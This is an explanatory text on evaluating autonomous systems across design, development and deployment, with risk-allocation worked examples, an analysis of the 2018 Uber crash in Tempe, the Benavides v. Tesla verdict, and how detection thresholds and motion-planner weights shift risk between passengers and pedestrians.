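# Evaluating autonomous systems across design, development and deployment

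## Lifecycle stages, evaluation and the distribution of risk

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each one. Examples include driverless taxis, drones that land themselves and software agents that do office work. When such a system fails, it rarely endangers everyone equally. A driverless taxi's seat belts and steel body protect its passengers but not a pedestrian crossing in front of it. Engineers and managers determine much of this difference in risk long before the first trip, when they choose the taxi's sensors, its braking rule and the streets where it will run.

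Lifecycle evaluation connects evidence from design, development and deployment so that evaluators can trace a danger found in service back to the choice that produced it. It draws on safety engineering, the checking of products against standards, and the ethics of risk. People in these fields often use the same words for different things, so the main terms need defining first.

### Autonomous systems and their operating conditions

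The definition above is a working one, because definitions of autonomy are often disputed. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network of safety engineers, chose not to define the word in its guidance because it assumed that people can generally recognise an autonomous system, even though a general definition is hard to write.

A robotaxi carries passengers with no driver on board and is driven by an automated driving system (ADS). SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the car industry's standard vocabulary, defines an ADS as hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. The taxonomy has six levels of automation, numbered 0 to 5, and uses the term ADS only for Levels 3 to 5. At Level 3, a person must stay ready to take over when the system alerts them. At Levels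 4 and 5, the system must be able to reach a safe stop by itself. The levels describe the role people are meant to have under the design, regardless of what they do in practice, so a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on is still the driver. A UN working-group agenda for December 2026, on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, refers to a 2026 edition of the taxonomy, so details may have changed.

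Below Level 5, an automated driving system works only under certain conditions, called its operational design domain (ODD). These can include weather, geography, time of day, speed and type of road. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. The edge of an ODD can be blurry. In another SAE example, a motorway system that needs visible lane lines continues through a short stretch of faded ones and asks the person to take over only if the fading lasts. Choosing the ODD is also one of the earliest decisions about who will face danger. For example, a robotaxi built for city centres will meet children on bicycles far more often than one that keeps to motorways.

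In aviation, a single control function can be autonomous while a pilot flies the rest of the mission. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe a drone for inspecting underground mines, where GPS does not work and the drone may lose its signal. If that happens, the drone retraces its path and lands without help. Its engineers considered hazards ranging from flying too close to a surface to causing a fire or an explosion.

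A software agent receives a goal, such as repairing a fault in a company's billing program, and then chooses the files to read, the edits to make and the commands to run. It has no body, so the harm it does usually reaches people through lost data, leaked records or wrong payments. Farrell and colleagues also describe DAISY, a hospital triage system that proposes diagnoses and investigations and leaves the final judgement to a clinician. DAISY falls just outside the definition because a person still decides each step, although it would come very close to meeting it if the clinician accepted every proposal.

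### Decisions in design, development and deployment

During design, the company decides what the system is for and how it should work. For a robotaxi, that includes the operational design domain (ODD), the number and position of the cameras, what the car does when a sensor fails, and whether a person stands by to help. During development, engineers build and check the system. They choose the driving data the software learns from, the situations to simulate, the balance between braking too often and braking too late, and the evidence they will require before release. Deployment begins when the system enters service. The company then decides which districts to serve and at what hours, how many cars each remote worker looks after, and what to record. A system can also return to an earlier stage. A software update sends a car already in service back through part of development, and a move to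 a new city means reconsidering the ODD.

Reversing a decision usually costs more at each later stage, because more work depends on it. Suppose the designers place a car's camera too high to see a small child close to the bumper. During design, moving it means changing a drawing. During development, engineers may have to record new driving data from the new position, retrain the software and repeat the tests. After deployment, the company must also take cars off the road and refit them, and perhaps go back to the regulator.

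Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues (2004), in *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle*, estimated how the cost of fixing a requirements error (a mistake in the statement of what a system must do) rises in projects on the scale of a large spacecraft or a military aircraft. Compared with fixing the error immediately, fixing it costs 3 to 8 times as much in the design phase, 7 to 16 times as much during manufacture, 21 to 78 times as much during integration and testing, and from 29 to more than 1,500 times as much once the system is in operation.

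Software on its own may not follow this pattern. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) studied 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found that late fixes did not consistently or substantially take more effort than early ones. A robotaxi combines software and hardware, so its maker can change a braking threshold with a download, but someone has to physically replace a badly placed camera. The download still needs new tests. Both studies measured only the cost or effort of repairs, so they don't account for people hurt before the repairs were made.

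### Testing, evaluation, audit and certification

People check systems at all these stages, and four words for checking are easy to confuse.

| Activity | Who does it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The developer or an independent laboratory | What does the system do under specified conditions? |
| Evaluation | The developer, a buyer, a regulator or an outside researcher | What does all the evidence imply about using this system for this purpose? |
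| Audit | Someone who did not do the work | Does the system, or the way its developer works, meet stated criteria? |
| Certification | An independent body | Will an outsider vouch that the system meets the requirements? |

Testing alone does not settle whether a product meets its requirements. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) describes three steps: someone examines the product and produces evidence, such as a test report or an audit report; someone decides whether the evidence demonstrates that the product meets the requirements; and someone issues a formal statement to that effect. It matters a good deal who carries out these steps. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes the first party (the maker), the second party (the buyer or user), the third party (an independent body with no interest in their dealings) and the government.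 Under the scheme in StandardsPortal's *Conformity Assessment Approaches*, a maker may test its own product and declare that it conforms, but only a third party can certify it.

A certificate covers only what the underlying standard covers. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot whose electrical cord meets a safety standard but whose heating element could still be dangerous. They also recommend performance standards over those that prescribe a design. A performance standard for a water pipe sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and lets the manufacturer choose copper or steel. This is good for innovation, but it also means that two manufacturers can get identical-looking certificates for designs that put different people in danger.

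New UN rules for automated driving combine several of these activities. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum for vehicle regulation adopted them on 24 June 2026. They require each manufacturer to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must also show that their test environments are credible and run audited safety management systems (processes for finding, controlling and reviewing safety risks) over the full life cycle. Government approval of the vehicle, the step closest to certification, is the subject of the new Regulation 185, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

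### Risk allocation

Risk analysts commonly define a risk by the probability of an unwanted event and the severity of its consequences. *Toward a Responsibility-Catering Prioritarian Ethical Theory of Risk* describes this as the prevailing definition in probabilistic risk analysis, which is widely used in transport, energy and aerospace, and adds that many philosophers and social scientists find it too narrow. One relevant shortcoming is that the definition leaves out the people who suffer the consequences.

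Risk allocation puts them back. It is the distribution of expected harm among groups of people that results from a system's design and use. For a group *g*, the risk is

$$R_g = \sum_h p_h \times H_{g,h}$$

where *h* runs over the hazards, *p* is the probability that a hazard occurs during a fixed amount of use, and *H* is the average harm to that group when it does. The sum of these figures over all groups is the aggregate risk.

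Two imaginary robotaxis, A and B, face two hazards. An unneeded emergency stop does 10 units of harm to passengers and none to pedestrians. A late stop for a pedestrian does 10 units to passengers and 90 to pedestrians. A's designers made its software brake at the slightest sign of a person, so it often stops unnecessarily. B's designers made its software wait for firmer evidence. The probabilities in the table are per million kilometres.

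| | Unneeded stop | Late stop | Passengers' risk | Pedestrians' risk | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 × 10 + 0.01 × 10 = 5.1 | 0.01 × 90 = 0.9 | 6.0 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 × 10 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5 | 0.05 × 90 = 4.5 | 6.0 |

The total risk is the same under A and B, but pedestrians bear 15% of it under A and 75% under B, solely because of one software setting.

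The formula gives a group's total risk, not the risk to any one member. If the cars pass a hundred pedestrians for every passenger they carry, the average pedestrian is safer than the average passenger even under B. The choice of groups can also hide differences in risk, since "pedestrians" includes both adults and small children, whom a sensor may detect less well. The probabilities are usually rough, too. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* points out that people reduce many unsettled questions to a number because they could not reason about the situation otherwise.

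Car companies face choices much like the one between A and B when they design real software. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) compared ways of planning a car's path, including an "egoistic" version that considers risk from the car's own perspective and a "collective" version that also considers the perspectives of other road users. It found that moving to the collective version raised the car's own risk cost by 7.45% to 8.71% and significantly lowered everyone else's. Risk cost is a calculated score, not a count of injuries, so the size of the effect on a real street is uncertain, though its direction is clear enough.

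Automation can also take a group out of danger altogether. The University of York's *Evaluating risks and benefits of RAS operation*, guidance on approving robotics and autonomous systems, notes that automating a task may create new risks but also remove an operator's exposure to a hazard, so approval often involves a trade-off between the two. The mine drone, for example, spares the inspector a trip underground, but anyone still working in the mine now has to share the tunnel with it.

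### Who is exposed, who decides and who benefits

Numbers like these don't show who chose the design or what they stood to gain. In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2018) first sorts the people concerned into three roles: those exposed to the risk, those who decide on it and those who benefit from it. One person can hold more than one role, and the analyst then looks for ethically troubling combinations. Hansson and Hélène Hermansson had earlier developed a set of questions about these roles, which Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand (2026) apply to nuclear power in *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors*. Two of the questions suit a robotaxi especially well: how far do the people exposed to the risk decide on it, and does the decision-maker benefit from other people's exposure?

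Robotaxis can endanger passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars, but also people who are nowhere near the road. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025) discusses the many incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency services. If a robotaxi delays an ambulance, the person waiting for it at home is put at risk.

Far fewer people make the decisions. Engineers and managers at the company set the ODD and the braking rule and choose the release date, and public officials permit or refuse the service. Passengers decide whether to get in, while pedestrians have almost no say. The company and its investors gain revenue and experience, and passengers get a ride. Other road users also benefit if the robotaxi crashes less often than the drivers it replaces, which has to be measured.

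*Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) describes how these roles were distributed in Chandler, Arizona, where in 2018 some residents slashed the tyres of self-driving test cars and threw rocks at them. One couple, whose ten-year-old son had nearly been hit, complained that nobody had asked them whether they "wanted to be part of their beta test". Companies had moved their trials to Arizona from states with stricter rules, and no law required anyone to consult residents. Residents had some reason to be afraid, because an experimental car had killed a pedestrian in nearby Tempe. In Hansson's terms, they were exposed to the risk but had little share in the decisions or the benefits. The companies and the state made the decisions, and the companies stood to benefit.

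### What an evaluator can examine

In one of SAE International's examples, a driverless car stops for an object that looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. An evaluator could examine the system's behaviour by measuring whether the car stops in time and how often it stops unnecessarily. The evaluator could also examine how the system interacts with its operator, the person assigned to supervise it or take over from it. Here the operator is the remote assistant, and the evaluator would check how quickly the assistant answers and whether the picture is clear enough to tell a bag from an animal. Finally, the evaluator could examine the decisions that shaped both the behaviour and the interaction, which include whether the car should ask for help, which cameras to fit and how many cars to assign to each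 assistant.

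## What behaviour tests and operator reviews miss

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's automated driving system was on, and the operator in the driver's seat was looking down at her phone. The operator's carelessness was part of the cause, but Uber had made several decisions over the previous months that left the pedestrian's safety almost entirely dependent on the operator.

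### The crash in Tempe

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, analysed the data the car recorded. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the sequence of events almost to the tenth of a second.

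| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Along the next lane or nowhere, alternately |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
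| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but now partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its recent movements. It predicted that anything labelled as a vehicle in a traffic lane would drive along that lane. It assigned no goal to an "unknown object", so it treated the object as standing still. Whenever the label changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions. The woman was crossing the road the whole time, but her label changed so often that the software rarely had any past movement from which to predict her path.

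The design also made no allowance for people who cross outside a crosswalk. The software could infer such a crossing from someone's movement, but only if it kept labelling that person as a pedestrian, and it never gave this woman that label. Uber knew that people jaywalked. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and its training course used motorised dummies to rehearse such encounters.

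### The emergency braking rule

The software finally predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, and its emergency rule took effect. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a jerk (the rate at which deceleration builds up) above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. It did not alert the operator when that second began.

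If the danger remained after the second was up and braking within the car's limits could still prevent the collision, the car braked. If braking could not prevent it, the car sounded a warning and began to slow gradually, but did not brake hard just to make the crash less severe. Uber told the NTSB that it held back the brakes because it worried that false alarms could send the car into violent manoeuvres for no reason.

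Some arithmetic shows what these limits cost. Assume a level road, enough grip and brakes that respond instantly. The car was doing about 44 mph, or 19.7 m/s, so at 7 m/s² it needs

$$t = \frac{v}{a} = \frac{19.7}{7} \approx 2.8 \text{ seconds}, \qquad d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{19.7^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 28 \text{ metres}$$

to stop. At a steady 44 mph, the car covers those 28 metres in 1.4 seconds. Full braking that began 1.4 seconds before impact would therefore just have stopped it in time, and the software recognised the emergency a fifth of a second too late for that.

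The jerk limit of 5 m/s³ lengthens the stopping distance because the brakes take 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s². With this limit, the car needs about 41 metres to stop, or 2.1 seconds' warning. The software had already been tracking the woman for three and a half seconds when 2.1 seconds remained before impact. If it had predicted her path correctly at any time in the first three seconds, the car could have stopped within Uber's limits.

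With 1.2 seconds left, the choice of limit still made a large difference to the impact speed. Constant braking at 7 m/s² removes 7 × 1.2 = 8.4 m/s, or about 19 mph. Braking under the jerk limit of 5 m/s³ removes ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 m/s, or about 8 mph. The table starts from the car's speed at that moment, 43 mph, and includes the looser jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash.

| Braking over the last 1.2 seconds | Speed lost | Speed remaining |
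|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s² at once | 19 mph | 24 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building at 20 m/s³ | 16 mph | 27 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building at 5 m/s³ | 8 mph | 35 mph |
| What happened (the car was slowing for a planned turn) | 4 mph | 39 mph |

These figures are a little pessimistic, because a braking car takes longer to arrive. Braking immediately at 7 m/s² over the remaining 22 metres or so would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph. But the comparison suggests that removing the one-second delay alone would have achieved little, since the jerk limit would still have let the car hit her at about 35 mph. An evaluator who stopped after finding the delay would have missed the jerk limit, which mattered more.

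The braking rule also shifted risk onto people crossing the road. Uber had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars in November 2017, so the rule spared one employee and the traffic behind the car some sudden stops. Nobody at Uber may have thought of the rule this way.

### The missing back-ups

The Volvo came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's design switched both off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to both companies, the two sets of radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands.

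Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on and with 20 variations in how the woman walked. In 17 of them the car avoided her without the driver's help, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked ideally. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the top of the range in which the system was supposed to handle pedestrians. Still, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got a similar result on a closed course with a real XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly. The conflict between Uber's system and Volvo's was a real technical problem, but Uber could have solved it earlier. After the crash, it changed the frequency of its own radars and worked out with Volvo which system's braking commands should take priority.

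Uber had also cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one. Until the autumn of 2017, one operator watched the road while the other made notes on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the person at the wheel, with a tablet that simplified the note-taking, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB pointed out that a second operator could have spotted the danger, and that having one in the car would have reminded the first of her job.

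### What each kind of check would have found

Uber's record on the road looked reassuring before the crash. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test fleet had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving autonomously, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car. None of the 37 involved an Uber car hitting a pedestrian.

The operator's record also looked good. She had finished at least three weeks of training, completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. A reviewer would have passed her on that record, but might not have after watching the video from the camera facing her. On the first loop of that evening's drive, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the stretch of road where the crash later happened.

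The following table compares what three kinds of check would probably have turned up before the crash.

| Problem | Behaviour test | Operator review | Design review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software ignores past movement when a label changes | A late reaction, if the test includes something hard to label | Nothing | The rule itself |
| Brakes wait one second and then build up slowly | A delay, if nobody takes over first | The lack of an alert, if the reviewer asks about it | Both limits, with their values |
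| No hard braking just to lessen a crash | Only in a test that ends in a collision | Nothing | The rule itself |
| Volvo's braking is off | Only by comparison with a standard Volvo | Nothing | The decision and the reason for it |
| One operator instead of two | Nothing while the car drives well | A heavier workload | The decision and the reason for it |
| This operator watches television | Nothing while the car drives well | The habit, on video | That some operator eventually will |

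Road tests seldom trigger the car's emergency rule, because a good operator takes over as soon as a situation looks dangerous. More careful operators therefore make a road test less informative about what the car would do without them.

Design reviews depend on the company having written down its rules and being willing to share them. They also can't identify which operator will stop paying attention, because that requires examining the operators themselves.

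### Why the problem is a general one

Tempe is one crash, at a company that the NTSB criticised severely. The reasons why tests and operator reviews fell short there apply much more widely:

1. The operator's task is itself designed. The developer decides what the operator must watch, for how long, with what alerts and with how much time to react. An operator review that takes the task as given can only ask whether someone performed it.
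2. Tests reveal what a system does in the situations that occur during them. The dangerous situations are often rare combinations, such as a person on foot, a bicycle, darkness, no crosswalk and a distracted operator.
3. Two systems can behave alike in every situation that a test happens to include and still distribute risk very differently.
4. So an evaluator who wants to know who bears the risk has to examine the decisions as well.

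The two imaginary robotaxis from the previous section illustrate the third step. Car A often brakes unnecessarily, and car B sometimes brakes too late for pedestrians. Suppose each drives 100,000 kilometres in a trial, and incidents occur independently at the rates given in that section. Car A has a 95% chance of finishing with no incident of either kind, and car B has a 98.5% chance, so most likely neither will have an incident. Over a million kilometres, the chances fall to 60% and 86%, so car B now looks like the better car, although it is five times as dangerous to pedestrians.

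The second step is the most open to challenge, because testers can stage rare events on a track or in simulation, as Thatcham Research did, instead of waiting for them. This works if somebody thinks of the right scenario, which is easiest for someone who knows the design. A tester who had read that Uber's software discarded an object's history when its label changed would have had reason to test it with something it could label as either a pedestrian or a bicycle.

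### The moral crumple zone

When an evaluation overlooks a system's design, the operator tends to get the blame after an accident. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. A person in a "moral crumple zone" takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it, and this protects the technology's reputation.

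One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators thought too much water was flowing through the system and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident far worse. Newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generators, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. A worker had also left a valve closed two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed its position. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and had kept the reactor running. Elish argues that an account of the accident that stops with the operators leaves out the people who designed the controls and ran the plant, though she doesn't claim that the operators did nothing wrong.

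She opens her article with Tempe, but the idea only partly fits that case. The operator at Three Mile Island was trying to do the job with bad information. The operator in Tempe had a clear view of the road and working brakes, and had been told not to use her phone. But she had no say in the braking rule, the disabled Volvo system or the decision to have her work alone. She faced criminal charges, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, while prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber.

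Experiments suggest that ordinary people divide blame in a similar way. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked participants about imaginary crashes in which a car controlled jointly by a person and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one of the two made a mistake, participants blamed that one more. When both made mistakes, as in Tempe, they blamed the machine less. The researchers warned that juries might be too lenient towards faulty automation. However, their participants read short descriptions, while a real jury may hear days of evidence about the design.

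### Benavides v. Tesla

One jury that did hear such evidence reached its verdict in August 2025. The case concerned Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which leaves the driver responsible for watching the road. In April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His Model S went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

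The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla's share of the compensation was more than $42 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

The plaintiffs' case rested largely on design decisions. They argued that the car should have had geofencing to stop drivers from using Autopilot where the crash happened, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane. Before the trial, the judge wrote that McGee's admitted carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly because he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025). Tesla had helped to shape such expectations. Marquette University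 Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 advertisement, later revealed to be staged, which told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons".

Tesla maintains that McGee alone was to blame. Business groups make the fullest public argument for Tesla's side in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They point out that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and they say that no 2019 car would have prevented the crash. They add that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane would also brake for phantom threats, and the car behind might then run into it. This is a fair point, because every threshold for braking puts somebody at risk, and Uber faced the same trade-off in Tempe. But it doesn't explain why the car had no camera to watch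 the driver, since a camera would not have made the car brake for anything.

The verdict may still be overturned. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the trial judge let it stand in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending in July 2026. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment, or at least reduce the punitive damages. The 33% is one jury's legal apportionment of fault, not a measurement of how much the design contributed to the crash.

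### If an attentive operator could have prevented it

The best objection to this argument is that the NTSB itself named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the Tempe crash. She streamed a television show throughout the trip and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and react. That would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

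This is an accurate account of that evening. The design did not force anyone to watch television, and Uber's mistakes do not excuse the operator. An evaluation that examined only the software would have missed a danger that Uber could have found by watching its own videos.

But the same reasoning applies to the design. If Uber had left Volvo's braking switched on, the crash would probably also have been avoided or been much milder. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors. It also cited research showing that people are very bad at monitoring automation and notice failures less often when failures are rare. A developer that improves its software may therefore make its operators less watchful.

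Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, even though it rarely checked operator videos and usually did so only after someone had reported a problem. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Midway through that period, Uber also reduced the number of people in each car from two to one.

An investigator can reasonably put the operator first among the causes, because she had the last clear chance to prevent the death. An evaluator assessing the system before a crash has to consider all 254 operators Uber employed in Tempe, and it was almost certain that one of them would look away at a bad moment. Working emergency brakes would have protected pedestrians whichever operator it was.

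### Whether measured outcomes are enough

A more radical objection is that evaluators should ignore design decisions and look only at how many people a system hurts, and which people, because that is what matters to the public. If the results are good, it makes no difference how the engineers achieved them, and no document can make up for bad results. A company can also write design records just to please a reviewer. Carnahan and Phelps's preference for performance standards, which leave engineers free to find better solutions, lends some support to this view.

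Uber's own paperwork supports part of this objection and shows why design records need to be checked against the systems they describe. The company had a policy against phones, a disciplinary policy and a drug-testing policy, but it enforced them so loosely that the operator never took a drug test, even after the crash. The NTSB was also unimpressed by the voluntary safety self-assessments that US developers could send to the federal government. Only 16 developers had sent one by late 2019, although 62 held permits to test in California, and the assessments varied widely in detail.

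When there are enough outcomes to judge by, they should also override claims about a system. If a company says that its braking rule protects pedestrians but a large fleet using the rule keeps hitting them, evaluators should trust the fleet's record.

Outcomes such as injuries and deaths can be counted only after they happen, and deaths are so rare per mile that measuring their rate takes an enormous distance. Even 50,000 trips around Uber's full 11.2-mile loop would total only 560,000 miles. By the time a company has gathered enough data, it has usually changed the software. A good record can also lose its value quickly. Some of Uber's 50,000 trips had two people in the car, so they provided little evidence about the safety of a car with one.

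Companies can also influence the figures they report. California requires developers to report how often their systems disengage and return control to a person. The NTSB noted the criticism that a developer could improve its figures by keeping the system in control longer in risky situations, which would make testing more dangerous. Companies may also fail to disclose data. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the judge in the Benavides case sanctioned Tesla after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

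Outcomes are better evidence than the design for frequent, minor harms in a large fleet with a stable design. Evaluators mostly have to examine the design when harms are rare and severe, or when a company must make a decision before release.

The business groups supporting Tesla also raise the problem of hindsight. After a crash, a missing feature looks like an obvious omission, and a jury may forget that hardly anyone offered it at the time. To prevent this, Florida law requires courts to judge a design by what was known when the product was made. But a court can do that only if it can find out what the designers knew, what alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. A dated design record is the best evidence of this, and keeping one helps a company that made a reasonable choice as much as it helps the people its product might hurt.

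## Finding the design decisions that set who bears the risk

A design record helps an evaluator only if it includes the decisions that would move expected harm from one group of people to another if changed. Most of the thousands of choices in building an automated car, such as the colour of the seats, do not affect anyone's safety. In automated driving, most of the decisions that shift harm concern the operational design domain (ODD), the sensors and their back-ups, the detection thresholds, the weights in the path-planning software, or who must act when the system fails.

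### The operational design domain

The ODD determines whom the car meets and limits how badly it can hurt them. A car's energy rises with the square of its speed, so lowering its top speed from 35 mph to 25 mph roughly halves the energy it can bring to a collision. Pedestrians and cyclists gain most from the lower limit, but it makes passengers' trips slower.

In *Besondere Anforderungen des automatisierten Fahrens an den Entwurf*, a German handbook chapter on the design of automated vehicles, Graubohm and Maurer (2024) note that developers can change part of a system's inherent risk by adjusting what it does and where it runs, but cannot remove the risk this way. Even a tightly restricted operational design domain contains an unlimited number of different situations, and developers don't know whether people will behave differently around driverless cars. Graubohm and Maurer therefore want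 developers to disclose the remaining risks during design, so that the public can debate how much risk is acceptable.

Conditions can also change during a trip. If fog comes down and the car stops in its lane, it endangers its passengers and whoever is driving behind. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, suggest designing the system to handle conditions somewhat beyond those it is expected to meet, or warning people when it nears the edge of its operational design domain (ODD). They concede that a system may have trouble detecting that edge, and that validating an ODD is still an open research problem. An evaluator should therefore find out what the car does when it leaves its ODD, as well as where it is allowed to drive.

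### Sensors and back-ups

Every sensor arrangement covers some areas better than others, and the people who are often in the poorly covered areas bear the extra risk. Cyclists, for example, spend much of their time beside or just behind cars. A car with excellent forward vision and weak side vision may protect its passengers well in a head-on emergency and still turn into a cyclist's path.

The effect of a back-up sensor depends on how the software combines the two signals. Suppose two sensors fail independently and each misses one pedestrian in 100. If the car brakes when either sensor detects someone, it misses only one pedestrian in 10,000, but it also brakes for false alarms from both sensors. If it brakes only when both detect someone, it has very few false alarms but misses about one pedestrian in 50. With the same hardware, the second rule misses almost 200 times as many pedestrians.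 An evaluator therefore learns little from the fact that a car has redundant sensors without knowing the rule for combining them.

Real sensors seldom fail independently. Darkness can disable two cameras at once, so pairing a camera with a radar is usually better than using two cameras.

### Detection thresholds

A detection threshold sets the confidence score a possible obstacle must reach before the software brakes. The following hypothetical example uses figures per 100 million kilometres and assumes that 0.2% of false hard brakings injure an occupant.

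| | Sensitive setting | Less sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| False hard brakings | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Occupants injured by them | 20 | 2 |
| Pedestrians injured | 10 | 26 |
| Total injured | 30 | 28 |

A manager who looked only at total injuries would choose the less sensitive setting, which injures two fewer people overall but 2.6 times as many pedestrians.

The total is a shaky guide here even for someone who cares about nothing else. If *p* is the share of false hard brakings that injure someone, the two totals are equal when

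$$10{,}000p + 10 = 1{,}000p + 26, \qquad p = \frac{16}{9{,}000} \approx 0.18\%$$

Below 0.18%, the sensitive setting has the lower total. At 0.1%, it injures 20 people and the less sensitive one injures 27. So the company would need to know a very small percentage precisely to say which setting injures fewer people. The total also counts a sore neck the same as a broken pelvis. The less sensitive setting injures 18 fewer occupants and 16 more pedestrians, so it does more harm overall if the average pedestrian injury is more than 1.125 times (18/16) as bad as the average occupant injury. Neither uncertainty affects the pedestrian figures of 10 and 26, which is a good reason to ask for results by group.

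The table also leaves out the people in the car behind, who may not be counted in anyone's figures, and it compares only two settings of the same equipment. A better sensor might reduce both false brakings and pedestrian injuries, so an evaluator should check whether the company considered one before accepting a trade-off.

A single cut-off can also make a system erratic. Larwood and colleagues give the example of a light that is green when a reading is above 50% and red otherwise, so tiny fluctuations around 50% keep switching it. Engineers can prevent this with hysteresis, which means using one threshold for switching on and a lower one for switching off. A pedestrian detector with hysteresis would not stop detecting a person it had already recognised because of one poor camera image. It would also be slower to resume driving after a false alarm, which again shifts a little risk and inconvenience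 to the people in the car.

### Weights in a motion planner

A motion planner is the software that chooses the car's path and speed over the next few seconds. It typically generates many possible paths, scores each for danger, delay and discomfort, and picks the one with the lowest weighted total. The weights determine how much the car will slow down or move over to make somebody else safer.

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that estimates, for every path, the probability of hitting each road user and the harm that would follow. The harm estimate depends on how much a collision would change each party's speed, and the lighter party's speed changes more. If a car of 1,800 kg hits a person of 80 kg, the person takes 96% of the change and the car 4%. The planner rejects any path above a maximum acceptable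 risk if a safer one is available. It then ranks the rest using comfort, progress and a risk cost:

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

*J*<sub>B</sub> is the average risk to everyone, *J*<sub>E</sub> is the average difference in risk between people, and *J*<sub>M</sub> depends on the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. *J*<sub>R</sub> is a discount for people who are responsible for the danger.

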